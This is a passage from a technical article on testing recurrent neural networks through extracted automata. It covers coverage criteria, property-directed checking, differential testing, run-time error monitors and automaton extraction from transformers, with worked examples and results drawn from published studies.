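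The recordings visited about 400 boxes on the coarsest grid and about 23,000 on the finest, but the total number of boxes grew much faster. *DeepCruiser* reports the same pattern on DeepSpeech 0.3.0, where 100 recordings covered 26.1% of the states with ten intervals per direction and 5.5% with a hundred. The tool then generated new recordings for 12 hours to raise coverage, which reached 43.2% and 28.4% respectively. The paper describes the tool as more effective on finer grids, since coverage grew by 416% on the finer grid and 66% on the coarser one. Much of that contrast comes from the finer grid's lower starting point, as its coverage rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 17 on the coarser grid.

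A coverage percentage therefore means little without the grid used to measure it, and two percentages are comparable only on the same grid. A very coarse grid can also hide important differences between test sets. Du and colleagues trained an LSTM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feeding it each image as a sequence. With two directions and five intervals, 100 correctly classified images covered 85.7% of the states. Another 10,000 images, all misclassified, reached no new states but raised transition coverage from 57.1% to 85.3%.

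The one-number network shows why refining the grid doesn't improve the tests. The word 0101 covers both states and all four transitions of the two-state parity automaton, but the network goes wrong only after seventeen 1s. The next table again uses a chain recorded from every word of up to 16 symbols, with *h* cut into equal intervals between 0 and 1. (The counts differ from those of the earlier grid search, which followed only one vector from each interval.)

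| Intervals | States | Covered by 0101 | Transitions | Covered by 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 20 | 14 | 21% | 28 | 14% |
| 40 | 17 | 18% | 32 | 13% |

Every row uses the same word, which has no chance of exposing the fault. From the lower percentages, the tester can at least see that there is more to try. But even 100% coverage on the finest grid isn't enough to expose the fault. The word 01 repeated sixteen times visits all 17 states and takes all 32 transitions, and the network classifies it correctly.

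Covering the exact 17-state DFA did expose the fault, because it has two further transitions that loop on the state for "16 or more". Taking the loop for the symbol 1 requires a seventeenth 1. No recorded word contained that many, so the chain lacks this transition. A coverage universe built from training data omits whatever is missing from that data, and the network may be least reliable there.

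### Generating tests to raise coverage

Coverage can also guide a search for new tests. The tool starts with a queue of inputs that the network handles correctly. It picks one, changes it slightly, for example by rotating or brightening an image, and runs the network on the result. If the network gets the changed input wrong, the tool records a fault. If the network is still right but the changed input reaches a state or transition that no earlier input had reached, the tool adds it to the queue so that it can be changed again.

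This search counts adversarial samples as faults. These are inputs that the network gets wrong after a change too small to affect what a person would see or hear. The correct answer comes from the original input, so the tester needs no other specification. This avoids the oracle problem, but it limits the search to one kind of fault, a lack of robustness near inputs that the network already handles. For speech, *DeepCruiser* uses eight transformations, such as adding white noise or changing the speed. It alters the volume, speed and clarity of a recording at most once each, so that the combined changes don't make the words unintelligible to a person.

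*DeepStellar* studies four systems: two versions of DeepSpeech, and an LSTM and a GRU that classify MNIST digits with about 98.6% accuracy. Du and colleagues used only the MNIST networks for the comparison with random testing. They started from 100 images and used the grid with three directions and ten intervals. They ran each strategy for six hours and averaged the results over five runs. DeepTest, the fourth strategy in the table, is an older tool that unrolls the RNN into an ordinary layered network and tries to activate as many of its neurons as possible.

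| Network | Strategy | State coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| GRU | guided by states | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| GRU | guided by transitions | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
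| GRU | random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

Both kinds of guidance found more adversarial samples than random testing. State guidance found about 39 times as many on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU, which is the source of the "3 to 40 times" in the companion paper. Most of the difference between those two ratios comes from random testing, which for some reason found nine times as many on the GRU as on the LSTM. Transition guidance had a smaller advantage, finding fewer than twice as many as random testing on the GRU.

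The results are good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that coverage measures the quality of a test suite. If it did, suites with higher coverage should reveal more faults. On the LSTM, state guidance found far more adversarial samples than random testing, even though it covered only 53% of the transitions and random testing covered 74%. Transition guidance matched or beat state guidance on both measures of coverage but found about half as many adversarial samples. Transition coverage is the stricter criterion, since taking every recorded transition also means visiting every state, but it guided the search less effectively here.

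There may also be fewer separate problems than samples. The 87,596 samples come from 100 original images, about 876 per image, and many may be slight variations on the same mistake. Du and colleagues call the samples unique but don't sort them by cause.

Du and colleagues also tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to variety. They added 1,100 adversarial recordings to the 100 originals for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, and separately added 1,100 recordings with ordinary distortions, which caused smaller transcription errors. On the coarsest of the three grids, state coverage rose from 67.9% to 74.1% with the adversarial recordings and to 74.5% with the distorted ones. On the finest grid, the adversarial recordings raised it to 13.9% and the distorted ones to 7.2%. So coverage can distinguish the two groups on a fine enough grid, but on a coarse grid any varied set of new inputs raises it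 about equally.

*DeepCruiser* offers less evidence on this point. It reports that distorted recordings tended to have more transcription errors when their states overlapped less with those of the original. This supports searching away from known states, but the finding compares single recordings with their originals, not test suites with one another. The 12-hour runs on speech also had no random baseline.

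### Clusters instead of boxes

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) object in *DeepCover* that a fixed grid doesn't reflect how the hidden states are distributed and that PCA may discard patterns the network relies on. They go back to k-means and cluster all the hidden vectors from the training data. If a test produces a vector too far from every cluster, the method creates a new state for it.

They describe the result as a state machine with inputs and outputs, but it can't run by itself. To find the next state or the output, the tester has to run the RNN and see which cluster its hidden vector falls into. The clusters label what the network does but don't predict it.

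Golshanrad and Faghih choose the number of clusters by looking at where inputs end. They call a cluster a final state if at least one training input ends in it, whatever the network outputs there.

- *Purity* is the share of inputs whose answer from the network is the commonest one in the cluster where they end.
- *Richness* is the average number of inputs that end in each final state.

Suppose seven inputs end in five clusters. Three clusters have one input each, and the other two have two inputs each, with a different answer from the network for each input. The most common answer in each cluster accounts for one input, so purity is 5/7, and richness is 7/5. Putting every input in its own cluster would give perfect purity, so a score called *goodness* multiplies purity to the tenth power by richness. Another measure, *scale*, is the number of final states divided by the number of possible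 answers, and is best at 1.

On MNIST, their clusters were purer than *DeepStellar*'s grids. For an LSTM, 25 clusters had a purity of 93%, compared with 76% for a grid with 655 states. For a GRU, the figures were 97% and 19%, but that grid had only seven states, and inputs ended in four of them. Four states can't separate ten digits, so a finer grid would probably have done much better.

These measures compare the clusters with the network's own answers, as a tester would want, but only on the training data. For the one-number network and all words of up to 16 symbols, two clusters divided at 0.5 have perfect purity, a scale of exactly 1 and a richness of about 65,500. The 17 clusters that an exact description needs are equally pure, but their scale is 8.5 and their richness is about 7,700. The two-state version therefore scores better on goodness, although it leaves out the fault. Preferring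 few, large clusters also risks mixing several of the states a correct automaton needs into one cluster, a risk that Muškardin and colleagues measured.

Golshanrad and Faghih define six coverage criteria, all based on where inputs end. None of them counts transitions.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| New final state | share of clusters where no training input ends but some test does |
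| Out-of-boundary final state | number of newly created states where a test ends |
| Basic final state | share of the training data's final states where some test also ends |
| Basic label and final state | the same, for pairs of a final state and the network's answer |
| Weighted basic label and final state | the same pairs, with common ones counting for more |
| Weighted label and final state | total for all pairs that the tests reach, with rare or new ones counting for more |

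The last criterion in the table adds 1/(*W* + 1) for each pair, where *W* is the number of training inputs with that pair. The total has no upper limit because tests can keep creating new states.

Golshanrad and Faghih use a statistical test to validate their criteria. They generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each by randomly transforming images or recordings of spoken commands. For each suite, they calculated the network's accuracy on all the inputs and on only those in the area a criterion covers, such as inputs that end in a new final state. This gives two sets of accuracies for each criterion. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets, and they treat a *p*-value below 5% as evidence that the criterion works.

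Golshanrad and Faghih ran the test on five networks, once with states from their own clusters and once with states from *DeepStellar*'s grids, so each criterion had ten cases. Three of their six criteria gave a significant difference in all ten, as did both of *DeepStellar*'s transition criteria. *DeepStellar*'s basic state coverage gave one in only five. Golshanrad and Faghih also list basic final state coverage among the consistent criteria, but in their tables it gave no significant difference in four of the ten cases.

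A significant result can show that the network's accuracy depends on where in its state space an input ends, and the same paper uses this to predict errors while the network is running. The result doesn't show that suites with higher coverage find more faults, because the statistical test never compares suites with high and low coverage. The test also ignores the direction of the difference. Inputs that end in a familiar cluster with a familiar answer may well be the ones the network gets right, in which case a suite could raise its coverage by adding easy inputs.

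There is also a statistical problem, because accuracy on part of a suite comes from fewer inputs than accuracy on the whole suite and so varies more from suite to suite. If a criterion covers a tenth of the inputs, the spread is about three times as wide even when the network is equally accurate everywhere. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any difference in distribution, including spread, and with 1,000 suites it would easily detect this difference. A more direct test would be to take many suites of the same size and check whether those with higher coverage contain more faults.

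This question remains open for neural networks in general. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They write that the field assumes greater coverage is linked to finding more errors, and they list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Golshanrad and Faghih cite a study by Harel and colleagues, who found no strong or positive correlation between neuron coverage and detecting defects.

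### Why the classical guarantee does not carry over

Model-based testing is trusted partly because of theorems that give conditions under which a test suite finds every fault. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why every such theorem needs an assumption about the system under test. No finite suite can rule out a fault that appears only on inputs longer than its longest test, so the tester assumes that the system belongs to a limited set of machines, called a fault domain. For the conformance tests described earlier, the fault domain is the set of all machines with at most *m* states.

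Vaandrager and Melse consider this assumption unrealistic for small *m*, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They instead propose a fault domain in which every state of the system lies within *k* symbols of a state the tester knows how to reach. They prove that several standard methods already find every fault in this larger domain. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general class of machines that includes DFAs.

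For the one-number network, the tester can start from the intended two-state automaton and reach its states with the empty word and the word 1. The network's most distant state, "16 or more", is fifteen further symbols away, so *k* must be 15. This gives essentially the same suite of nearly 200,000 words that the bound of 17 states required. The new theorem guarantees that this suite would find every fault in machines with up to 98,303 states, provided that each state can be reached within fifteen symbols after one of those two words. But the theorem doesn't shorten the search for a fault at the end of a long chain of states.

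These theorems compare a system with a specification, so a failed test reveals a bug. An extracted automaton comes from the system itself. The same kind of suite is still useful for checking it, and *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) studies suites that are complete for a learned hypothesis, assuming the real system has at most *k* more states. But the guarantee then covers only whether the automaton matches the network, so a failed test means the extraction was wrong, and the network's output may have been right.

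The theorems apply even less to coverage of a DTMC. They require a predicted output for every test, and a DTMC doesn't provide one. They also depend on the middle parts and distinguishing suffixes of the conformance tests, whereas *DeepStellar*'s criteria count only visits to states and transitions. A tester whose specification is an automaton can get the guarantee without extraction by running the conformance suite directly on the network.

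### Finding what the tests have missed

Coverage can still be useful without a guarantee, even though high coverage isn't a good reason to stop testing. If the training data reach a box that the tests never reach, the tests have a gap, and the tester can find it without knowing the right answer for any input. Low coverage on a reasonable grid is therefore a good reason to test more. Because finding gaps requires no labels, coverage is also a reasonable way to choose which inputs to label when labels are expensive. Guo and colleagues devote a large part of their survey to this use.

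Boundary coverage is the best support for this view, at least on the one-number network. With 20 intervals and training words of up to 16 symbols, a word of seventeen 1s takes *h* to 0.583, in a box that the training data never visited but that is one step from a box it did visit. A search for boundary states would therefore keep this word, which would not count as covering anything new under basic state and transition coverage. With only two intervals, there would be no unvisited boxes to find.

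A high boundary score may be impossible to reach. In this example, five boxes lie one step outside the training data, and no word leads to three of them. Du and colleagues also found boundary states very hard to reach on MNIST. On the LSTM, transition guidance covered 2.0% of the boundary states within three steps of the training data, random testing covered 1.9% and state guidance covered 1.5%. A tester can't tell from such figures how many of the remaining boxes the network could enter.

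What a coverage figure shows also depends on whether the tests were generated to raise it. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures coverage directly on the gates and hidden states of an LSTM, without building a state machine. Its test generator deliberately doesn't target the coverage measures, to avoid what the paper calls "gaming against criteria". Tests written to reach uncovered boxes will reach them whether or not they are good tests, so the resulting percentage is no longer independent evidence about the suite. *DeepStellar* uses coverage as its target, which makes sense for finding adversarial samples, but its final coverage figures then mainly measure how well the search worked.

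Even when coverage leads to an input the network gets wrong, such as seventeen 1s, the tester still has to recognise the failure, and the chain doesn't provide a correct answer to compare with the network's.

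## Using the automaton to judge whether outputs are right

An extracted automaton predicts an answer for every word, but it is not an independent oracle because its predictions come from the network under test. If the automaton matches the network perfectly, as the 17-state automaton matches the one-number network, every test passes, whatever mistakes the network makes.

An imperfect automaton disagrees with its network on some words. If the answers are yes or no, exactly one of the two is right on each of those words, but the extraction doesn't show which. For example, the two-state parity automaton correctly accepts seventeen 1s, which the network wrongly rejects. An automaton that rejects every word is wrong about the word 1, which the network correctly accepts. That automaton and the network agree on seventeen 1s, but both are wrong to reject them.

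The small automata in Omlin and Giles's experiments were often right where their networks were wrong, so a tester might trust the automaton whenever it is small. This assumes that the intended rule is simple. That is reasonable for the Tomita grammars, but it is an assumption about the task, so extracting an automaton from the network cannot confirm it.

To call an output wrong, the tester needs a reference that doesn't come from the network. The reference may be a known rule, a formal property, a second network or a record of past behaviour. Each can lead to false alarms, where the tester suspects a correct output, and to misses, where a wrong output goes unnoticed.

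### Checking words against a known rule

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, for which they knew the rule. A valid address starts with a letter, followed by any number of letters or digits, an @, at least one letter or digit, and an ending such as .com, .net or .co.uk. The network was 100% accurate on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Their query-based extraction then returned these eight counterexamples, the first of which they had supplied themselves.

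| Word | Seconds to find | Automaton | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0@m.com | supplied | reject | accept | accept |
| @@y.net | 2.93 | accept | reject | reject |
| 25.net | 1.60 | reject | **accept** | reject |
| 5x.nem | 2.34 | reject | **accept** | reject |
| 0ch.nom | 8.01 | accept | reject | reject |
| 9s.not | 3.29 | accept | reject | reject |
| 2hs.net | 3.56 | reject | **accept** | reject |
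| @cp.net | 4.43 | accept | reject | reject |

The network was wrong on three of the words and the automaton on the other five. A tester needs the last column to tell the network's bugs from the automaton's. The network's bugs are then obvious, because the three words it wrongly accepts don't contain an @.

The last column may contain a mistake. The rule printed by Weiss and colleagues requires a letter at the start, which would make 0@m.com invalid, but they list it as valid. If the printed rule is the intended one, the network is wrong on four words. A mistake in the reference can cause a false alarm or, as it would here, hide a fault.

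The experiment failed to extract an accurate automaton. L* proposed one with 134 states after 178 seconds, received one more counterexample, and was still updating its table when the 400-second limit ran out. The 134-state automaton's accuracy on the training words was close to that of random guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned. The automaton was not useful for predicting outputs or measuring coverage, but the search for errors in it had revealed three errors in the network.

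Random testing did worse, finding no disagreement beyond the supplied word in the same 400 seconds. The 38-symbol alphabet allows about three billion six-symbol words, so a random draw has almost no chance of producing 25.net or anything like it.

Here the tester uses extraction to find words worth inspecting, and uses the rule to judge whether the network's outputs are right. The tester can still miss a fault if the search ends too soon, or if the automaton and the network make the same mistake, since the tester never sees words on which they agree.

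### Checking a formal property

For many tasks, nobody can write down the complete rule, but someone can state part of it. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that should recognise valid XML documents. Valid XML isn't a regular language, but a DFA can express the requirement that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. If the network accepts a document that breaks this requirement, it has made a mistake, regardless of the other rules.

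*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method for checking whether every word a network accepts also satisfies a given property. The method combines L* with model checking, which searches a finite model exhaustively for violations of a property.

1. L* queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. The model checker looks for a word that the automaton accepts and the property forbids. It can do this exactly by stepping through the two finite machines together.
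3. If there is such a word, run the network on it. If the network accepts the word too, report a bug. If the network rejects it, the automaton was wrong, so return the word to L* as a counterexample.
4. If there is no such word, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Return any such word to L*. If none turns up, report that the property holds.

Step 3 breaks the circularity by checking the network's actual behavior against the property. The automaton only supplies candidate violations, so every reported bug is a real violation of the property.

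A report that the property holds doesn't prove that the network never violates it. The automaton accepts no forbidden word at that point, so it disagrees with the network on any forbidden word the network accepts. If the random check limits disagreements to a share ε of words, it also limits violations to ε. Like the PAC guarantee, this limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled.

This method can miss the fault in the one-number network if the tester checks the wrong property. Suppose the property is that the network accepts only words with an odd number of 1s. The network satisfies it, because its only fault is to reject words it should accept. To find the fault, the tester has to check that the network accepts *every* word with an odd number of 1s. Khmelnitsky and colleagues handle such requirements by inverting the network's outputs.

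Even then, L* first proposes the two-state automaton, which satisfies the requirement, so finding the fault depends on the random check. About 2.5% of the sampled words reveal the fault if they average ten symbols, but only about 0.01% do if they average three. With ε and the tolerated risk both at 0.0005, as in the experiments below, the first check draws about 16,600 words and has roughly a one-in-six chance of missing the fault if they average three symbols.

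### How well property-directed checking works

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their loop with two simpler methods. One draws random words and checks the network's answers directly against the property. The other extracts a complete automaton and then model-checks it. They trained 30 LSTMs on random regular languages with five symbols and automata of up to 30 states. They made the properties by taking each language's automaton and turning some of its rejecting states into accepting ones. This gave 138 network-property pairs, each with a ten-minute limit.

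| Method | Average time | Pairs with a mistake found | Average length of the failing word | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found mistakes in the most pairs, but the property-directed method took less than a quarter of the time and a tenth of the queries. It also found shorter failing words, and one of 11 symbols is much easier to diagnose than one of 111. The advantage over full extraction is clearer. The final automata had 26 states on average with the property-directed method and 319 with full extraction, which spent most of its effort on details irrelevant to the property.

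The way the loop draws words in step 4 also makes a large difference. In another comparison on the same networks, drawing words using the current automaton led to 109 mistakes, and drawing them at random led to 94. A search that favoured words on which the network was nearly undecided led to only 30.

The automaton can also help find more failing words from a single one. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the extracted automaton the symbols abce formed a loop back to the same state. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all the resulting words. They automated this by trying the loops at each point along a failing word. If more than 20 of the 100 repetitions failed, they recorded a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of the 109 failing words.

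This helps when thousands of failing inputs share a cause, as can happen in coverage-guided testing. For the one-number network, appending 11 to the run of seventeen 1s any number of times always gives another failure. A tester who sees this pattern can tell that the network has a problem with long runs, not just with one unusual word.

The same loop can check robustness. The tester takes a word the network classifies correctly, builds an automaton for all words within a few edits of it, and checks that the network gives them all the same answer. The tester doesn't need a rule for the whole task, but must choose edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. In a parity task, changing a 0 to a 1 changes the correct answer, so a check that allowed this edit would report false alarms.

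Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced black-box checking for ordinary software in 1999. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) first systematically evaluated how quickly the method finds bugs, using 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. When the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate automaton found violations with 3% of the queries needed to learn the full model and then check it. On a set of industrial benchmarks that included systems too complex to learn fully, the method found 96% of the violations. None of the systems was a neural network, but the result fits the gap between 26 and 319 states in the LSTM experiments.

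Pellen and colleagues also add a monitor that checks the answer to every query against the specification, so the tester learns of a violation at once. Without the monitor, a random word that reveals a violation in step 4 of the loop above goes back to L*, and the tester finds the bug only after the automaton has improved.

### What happens without confirmation

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, show why step 3 matters. They trained a network on sequences of actions from a model of a car's cruise control, and it was 99.91% accurate on 16,000 test sequences. They then checked whether a brake action occurs only if the driver has accelerated since the last brake. They extracted automata from the network several times with different settings, and five violated this property.

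All five were false alarms, because the network rejected every forbidden sequence that the model checker had found in the automata. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million more sequences for each of the five automata and found no forbidden sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted. A tester who relied on the automata alone would have reported a safety fault that, as far as anyone could find, the network did not have.

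Their own method avoids this by using L* to learn the set of violations directly, without building an automaton for the network. A violation is a word that the network accepts and the property forbids. The method answers each membership query by running the word through both the network and the property, so any word that gets a yes is a real violation. If L* ends with an automaton that accepts nothing, violations are probably rare among words like those sampled. Every run on the cruise controller ended this way in under a second.

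When there are violations, the learned automaton describes them. Mayr and colleagues planted a fault in a model of an online shop so that customers could make a purchase with an empty shopping cart, and trained a network on sequences from the faulty model. The network scored 100% on 16,000 test sequences, but their labels came from the same model and so couldn't reveal the fault. The method checked the network against a separately written property and found violations in every run. The automaton showed that the fault could occur whenever a customer had opened a session and viewed the list of products.

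Another network checked the logs of a distributed file system for signs of security problems. It never classified an abnormal log as normal in its test data, but the method showed that it could.

Checking a property can still miss many mistakes, because it only detects violations of that property. Even a confirmed violation can be a false alarm if the property itself is wrong, for example because it forbids something that users legitimately do.

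### Comparing two networks

If nobody can state even a partial rule, the tester can use differential testing, which means training a second network for the same task and looking for words on which the two disagree. One way to find such words is to extract an automaton from each network and step through the two automata together, looking for words on which they differ. The tester must then run those words on both networks, because the difference may come from a poor extraction.

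The method of Mayr and colleagues can compare two networks without the separate automata, because the "property" can be any program that classifies words, including another network. L* then learns the set of words on which the two networks disagree. They tried this with one network trained on Tomita's grammar 5, which contains the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and another trained on a subset of it. Both networks passed a check that they accepted only words in grammar 5, with an error of 0.001 and a confidence of 99.99%. The comparison nevertheless produced an automaton for the words on which they disagreed, and on inspection the second network was found to reject the empty word, which belongs to grammar 5.

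The earlier check could not have found this, because rejecting too much does not break a rule about what a network may accept. But Mayr and colleagues had trained the second network on a smaller language, so they expected a difference. The experiment demonstrates the technique but does not show how often it would find faults in networks trained for the same purpose.

A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong, but not which. If the tester cares about only one of them, a disagreement caused by the other is a false alarm. Faults that the networks share go unnoticed, and networks trained on the same data may well share many.

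For example, suppose a second one-number network replaces *h* with 0.975 − 0.95*h* on each 1. Its errors build up more slowly, so it correctly accepts words with an odd number of 1s up to 31 and wrongly rejects those with 33 or more. The two networks disagree on words with an odd number of 1s from 17 to 31, which exposes the first network's fault. On random words of 100 symbols, which nearly always contain more than 31 ones, they almost never disagree, although both are wrong about half the time.

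Adding a third network and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If the third behaves like the first, the two outvote the only network that is right on seventeen 1s.

The idea also extends beyond classifiers to reinforcement-learning agents. These agents are trained through rewards for good results, so there may be no list of correct actions to test them against. Muškardin learned models of the environments in which such agents act and used the models for differential testing of the agents.

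### Warnings at run time

Once a network is in use, people may not know the right answer to a new input in time to check the network's output. A monitor can still compare the input's path through the extracted states with the paths of earlier inputs, and warn if it looks unusual or risky. A warning is a reason to ask a person or switch to a backup system, but it does not show that the output is wrong, because the monitor has no expected output to compare it with.

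For the one-number network, a simple monitor could divide *h* into 20 intervals and warn whenever a word ends in an interval that no training word reached. With training words of up to 16 symbols, it warns about every word that the network gets wrong. It does not warn about words with 18 or 20 1s, which the network correctly rejects. But it does warn about words with larger even numbers of 1s, which the network also gets right. On random words of 100 symbols, it therefore warns nearly every time, and about half the warnings are false alarms. With only two intervals, it never warns, even when the network is wrong.

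DeepStellar, the coverage tool described earlier, also uses its Markov chain to detect adversarial samples. It measures how similar the paths of different inputs are, because an altered input may be assigned to a class but follow a path unlike those of the class's ordinary members. The method could raise a false alarm on an unusual but harmless input, such as a recording of a rare accent, and it would miss an altered input that follows a familiar path.

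In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih predict errors from the network's past mistakes rather than from unfamiliarity alone. They take features of each input's path through their clusters and train a tree-based classifier to predict whether the network will get the input wrong. The correct labels, which show where the network has failed before, serve as the independent reference. The classifier can therefore learn that a common path often leads to errors, which a monitor for unusual paths would miss, but it may miss new kinds of error that don't resemble the old ones.

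On handwritten digits and short spoken commands, the predictor's area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.8. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.8 is useful for ranking inputs, but it doesn't mean 80% of warnings are correct.

Suppose a predictor of about this quality flags 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, and the network is wrong on 2% of inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, the network gets 200 wrong, and the predictor flags 150 of those. It also flags 2,450 of the 9,800 right answers, so only about 6% of its warnings are for real errors. This may be acceptable if a warning leads to a quick second check, but not if it stops a machine.

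Some recent work on run-time detection doesn't use automata. *NeuroTrace* (2026) records how information flows between a network's layers as a graph and looks for disruption that adversarial changes may cause. It was developed with image classifiers and malware detectors.

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates how easily a small change to the input would change the output. It defines robustness at one position in a sequence as the probability that the output there stays the same after a random replacement. In its example, a network judges the opinion at each word of "I really like that movie". The word "that" is equally likely to become "the", become "this" or stay as it is. If two of these three options give the original output, the robustness at "that" is 2/3.

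Measuring an input's robustness directly would mean running the network on many altered versions of it. Marble does most of the computation in advance. It groups similar hidden states from the training data, measures the robustness of the transitions between groups, and refines the groups until the stored estimates are close to the measured values. For a new input, it can look up an estimate in 0.03 seconds on average, while POPQORN, an existing verification tool, needed 52.8 minutes.

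Du and colleagues tested Marble on six LSTMs and GRUs that classified news headlines, toxic comments and the sentiment of texts. Attacks succeeded more often on the inputs that Marble rated least robust than on those that POPQORN rated least robust, and less often on the inputs that Marble rated most robust than on those that POPQORN rated most robust. Marble's estimates therefore seem to predict well which answers an attacker could change.

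A network can be robustly wrong, so robustness does not show which answers are right. Every word that the one-number network gets wrong contains at least seventeen 1s. Changing any one symbol leaves at least sixteen, and the network rejects the new word too, so its robustness on all its mistakes is 1. On the word 1, which it classifies correctly, replacing the symbol with a random 0 or 1 changes the answer half the time, so its robustness there is ½. Parity is an unusual task because changing one symbol should change the answer, but a toxic-comment detector that misses a category of insults could have the same problem. It would keep classifying such a comment as harmless whichever word the tester replaced, and a monitor that relied on robustness would give no warning.

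## Why the method did not carry over to transformers

Researchers developed these extraction methods for RNNs, which transformers have since replaced in most language processing. A transformer has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, so a tester can't partition such states or step from one to the next. Researchers have still extracted correct automata from small transformers by querying them. For large language models, the bigger obstacle is the number of different tokens (words and word fragments) that the model can read, because extraction takes more queries as that number grows.

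### What a transformer keeps from one symbol to the next

A transformer turns each symbol into three vectors, known as its query, key and value. To process the symbol at position *n*, a one-layer transformer compares that symbol's query with the keys of all the symbols so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

*h*ₙ = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ), where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q*ₙ · *k*ᵢ)

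This operation is attention. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) show that an RNN can compute it exactly by reading the keys and values in order and keeping two running figures, one for the weights and one for the values. But every weight depends on *q*ₙ, the query of the newest symbol, so when another symbol arrives, all the weights change and the RNN has to start again from the first symbol. A tester therefore can't carry the running figures forward as a state. A working transformer stores the keys and values instead, and this record grows with every symbol.

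The older methods need a fixed-length vector after every prefix that encodes the model's full state, as *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* explains. A transformer's *h*ₙ has a fixed length, but the next step also uses the stored keys and values, so two prefixes can have the same *h*ₙ and still lead to different vectors after the same symbol. Kolen's objection was about vectors that are close together, but in a transformer even identical vectors can lead to different behaviour. A tester also cannot set the transformer to the centre of a cluster and feed in a symbol, as the k-means baseline does with an RNN.

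The model that Agarwal and colleagues analyse has one layer and no information about positions. Identical symbols therefore have identical keys and values, and *h*ₙ depends only on the newest symbol and on how many times each symbol has occurred. These counts could serve as a state, although they can grow without limit. Practical transformers usually mark each symbol's position and stack many layers, so the counts are no longer enough.

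### Training an RNN to imitate the transformer

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) works around the missing state by putting an RNN between the transformer and the automaton. It starts with BERT, a transformer widely used for classifying text. BERT adds a special marker at the start of each text and bases its answer on the marker's final vector. Every symbol attends to later symbols as well as earlier ones, so adding a symbol at the end can change all the vectors.

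1. Train the transformer on a set of labelled words, about half of them in the language. The sets contain on the order of a thousand words.
2. Record the transformer's answer to each word and the marker's final vector.
3. Train an RNN to reproduce both. One penalty applies when its answers differ from the transformer's, and another grows with the distance between its last hidden state and the marker's vector. The RNN uses a frozen copy of the transformer's classifier.
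4. Extract a DFA from the RNN using L* and the partition method of Weiss and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also justify using an RNN by saying that position marks make a transformer non-deterministic. This isn't quite right, because a trained transformer normally gives the same answer whenever it reads the same word. Position marks are a problem because they let the same symbol have different effects at different positions, whereas a DFA has only one transition for each state and symbol.

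They tested the procedure on 16 regular languages. The table shows how often each pair agreed.

| Language | Transformer with intended language | RNN with transformer | Automaton with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simple languages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested to depth 2 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Brackets nested to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
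| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The eight simple languages are Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, the binary numbers divisible by 2 and by 4, and repetitions of the blocks *aa* and *abab*. The second penalty in step 3 seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the automaton's agreement fell from 76% to 51% on Tomita 6 and by about five percentage points on three other languages.

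### A match of 99.6% that may mean nothing

The parity row is puzzling because the automaton agreed with the transformer on almost all the words, while the RNN agreed with the transformer on only half. L* learned the automaton by querying the RNN, so the automaton should resemble the RNN more than the transformer. If all three figures come from the same words, the automaton agreed with the RNN on between 49.6% and 50.3% of them, which makes it a very poor description of the network it came from.

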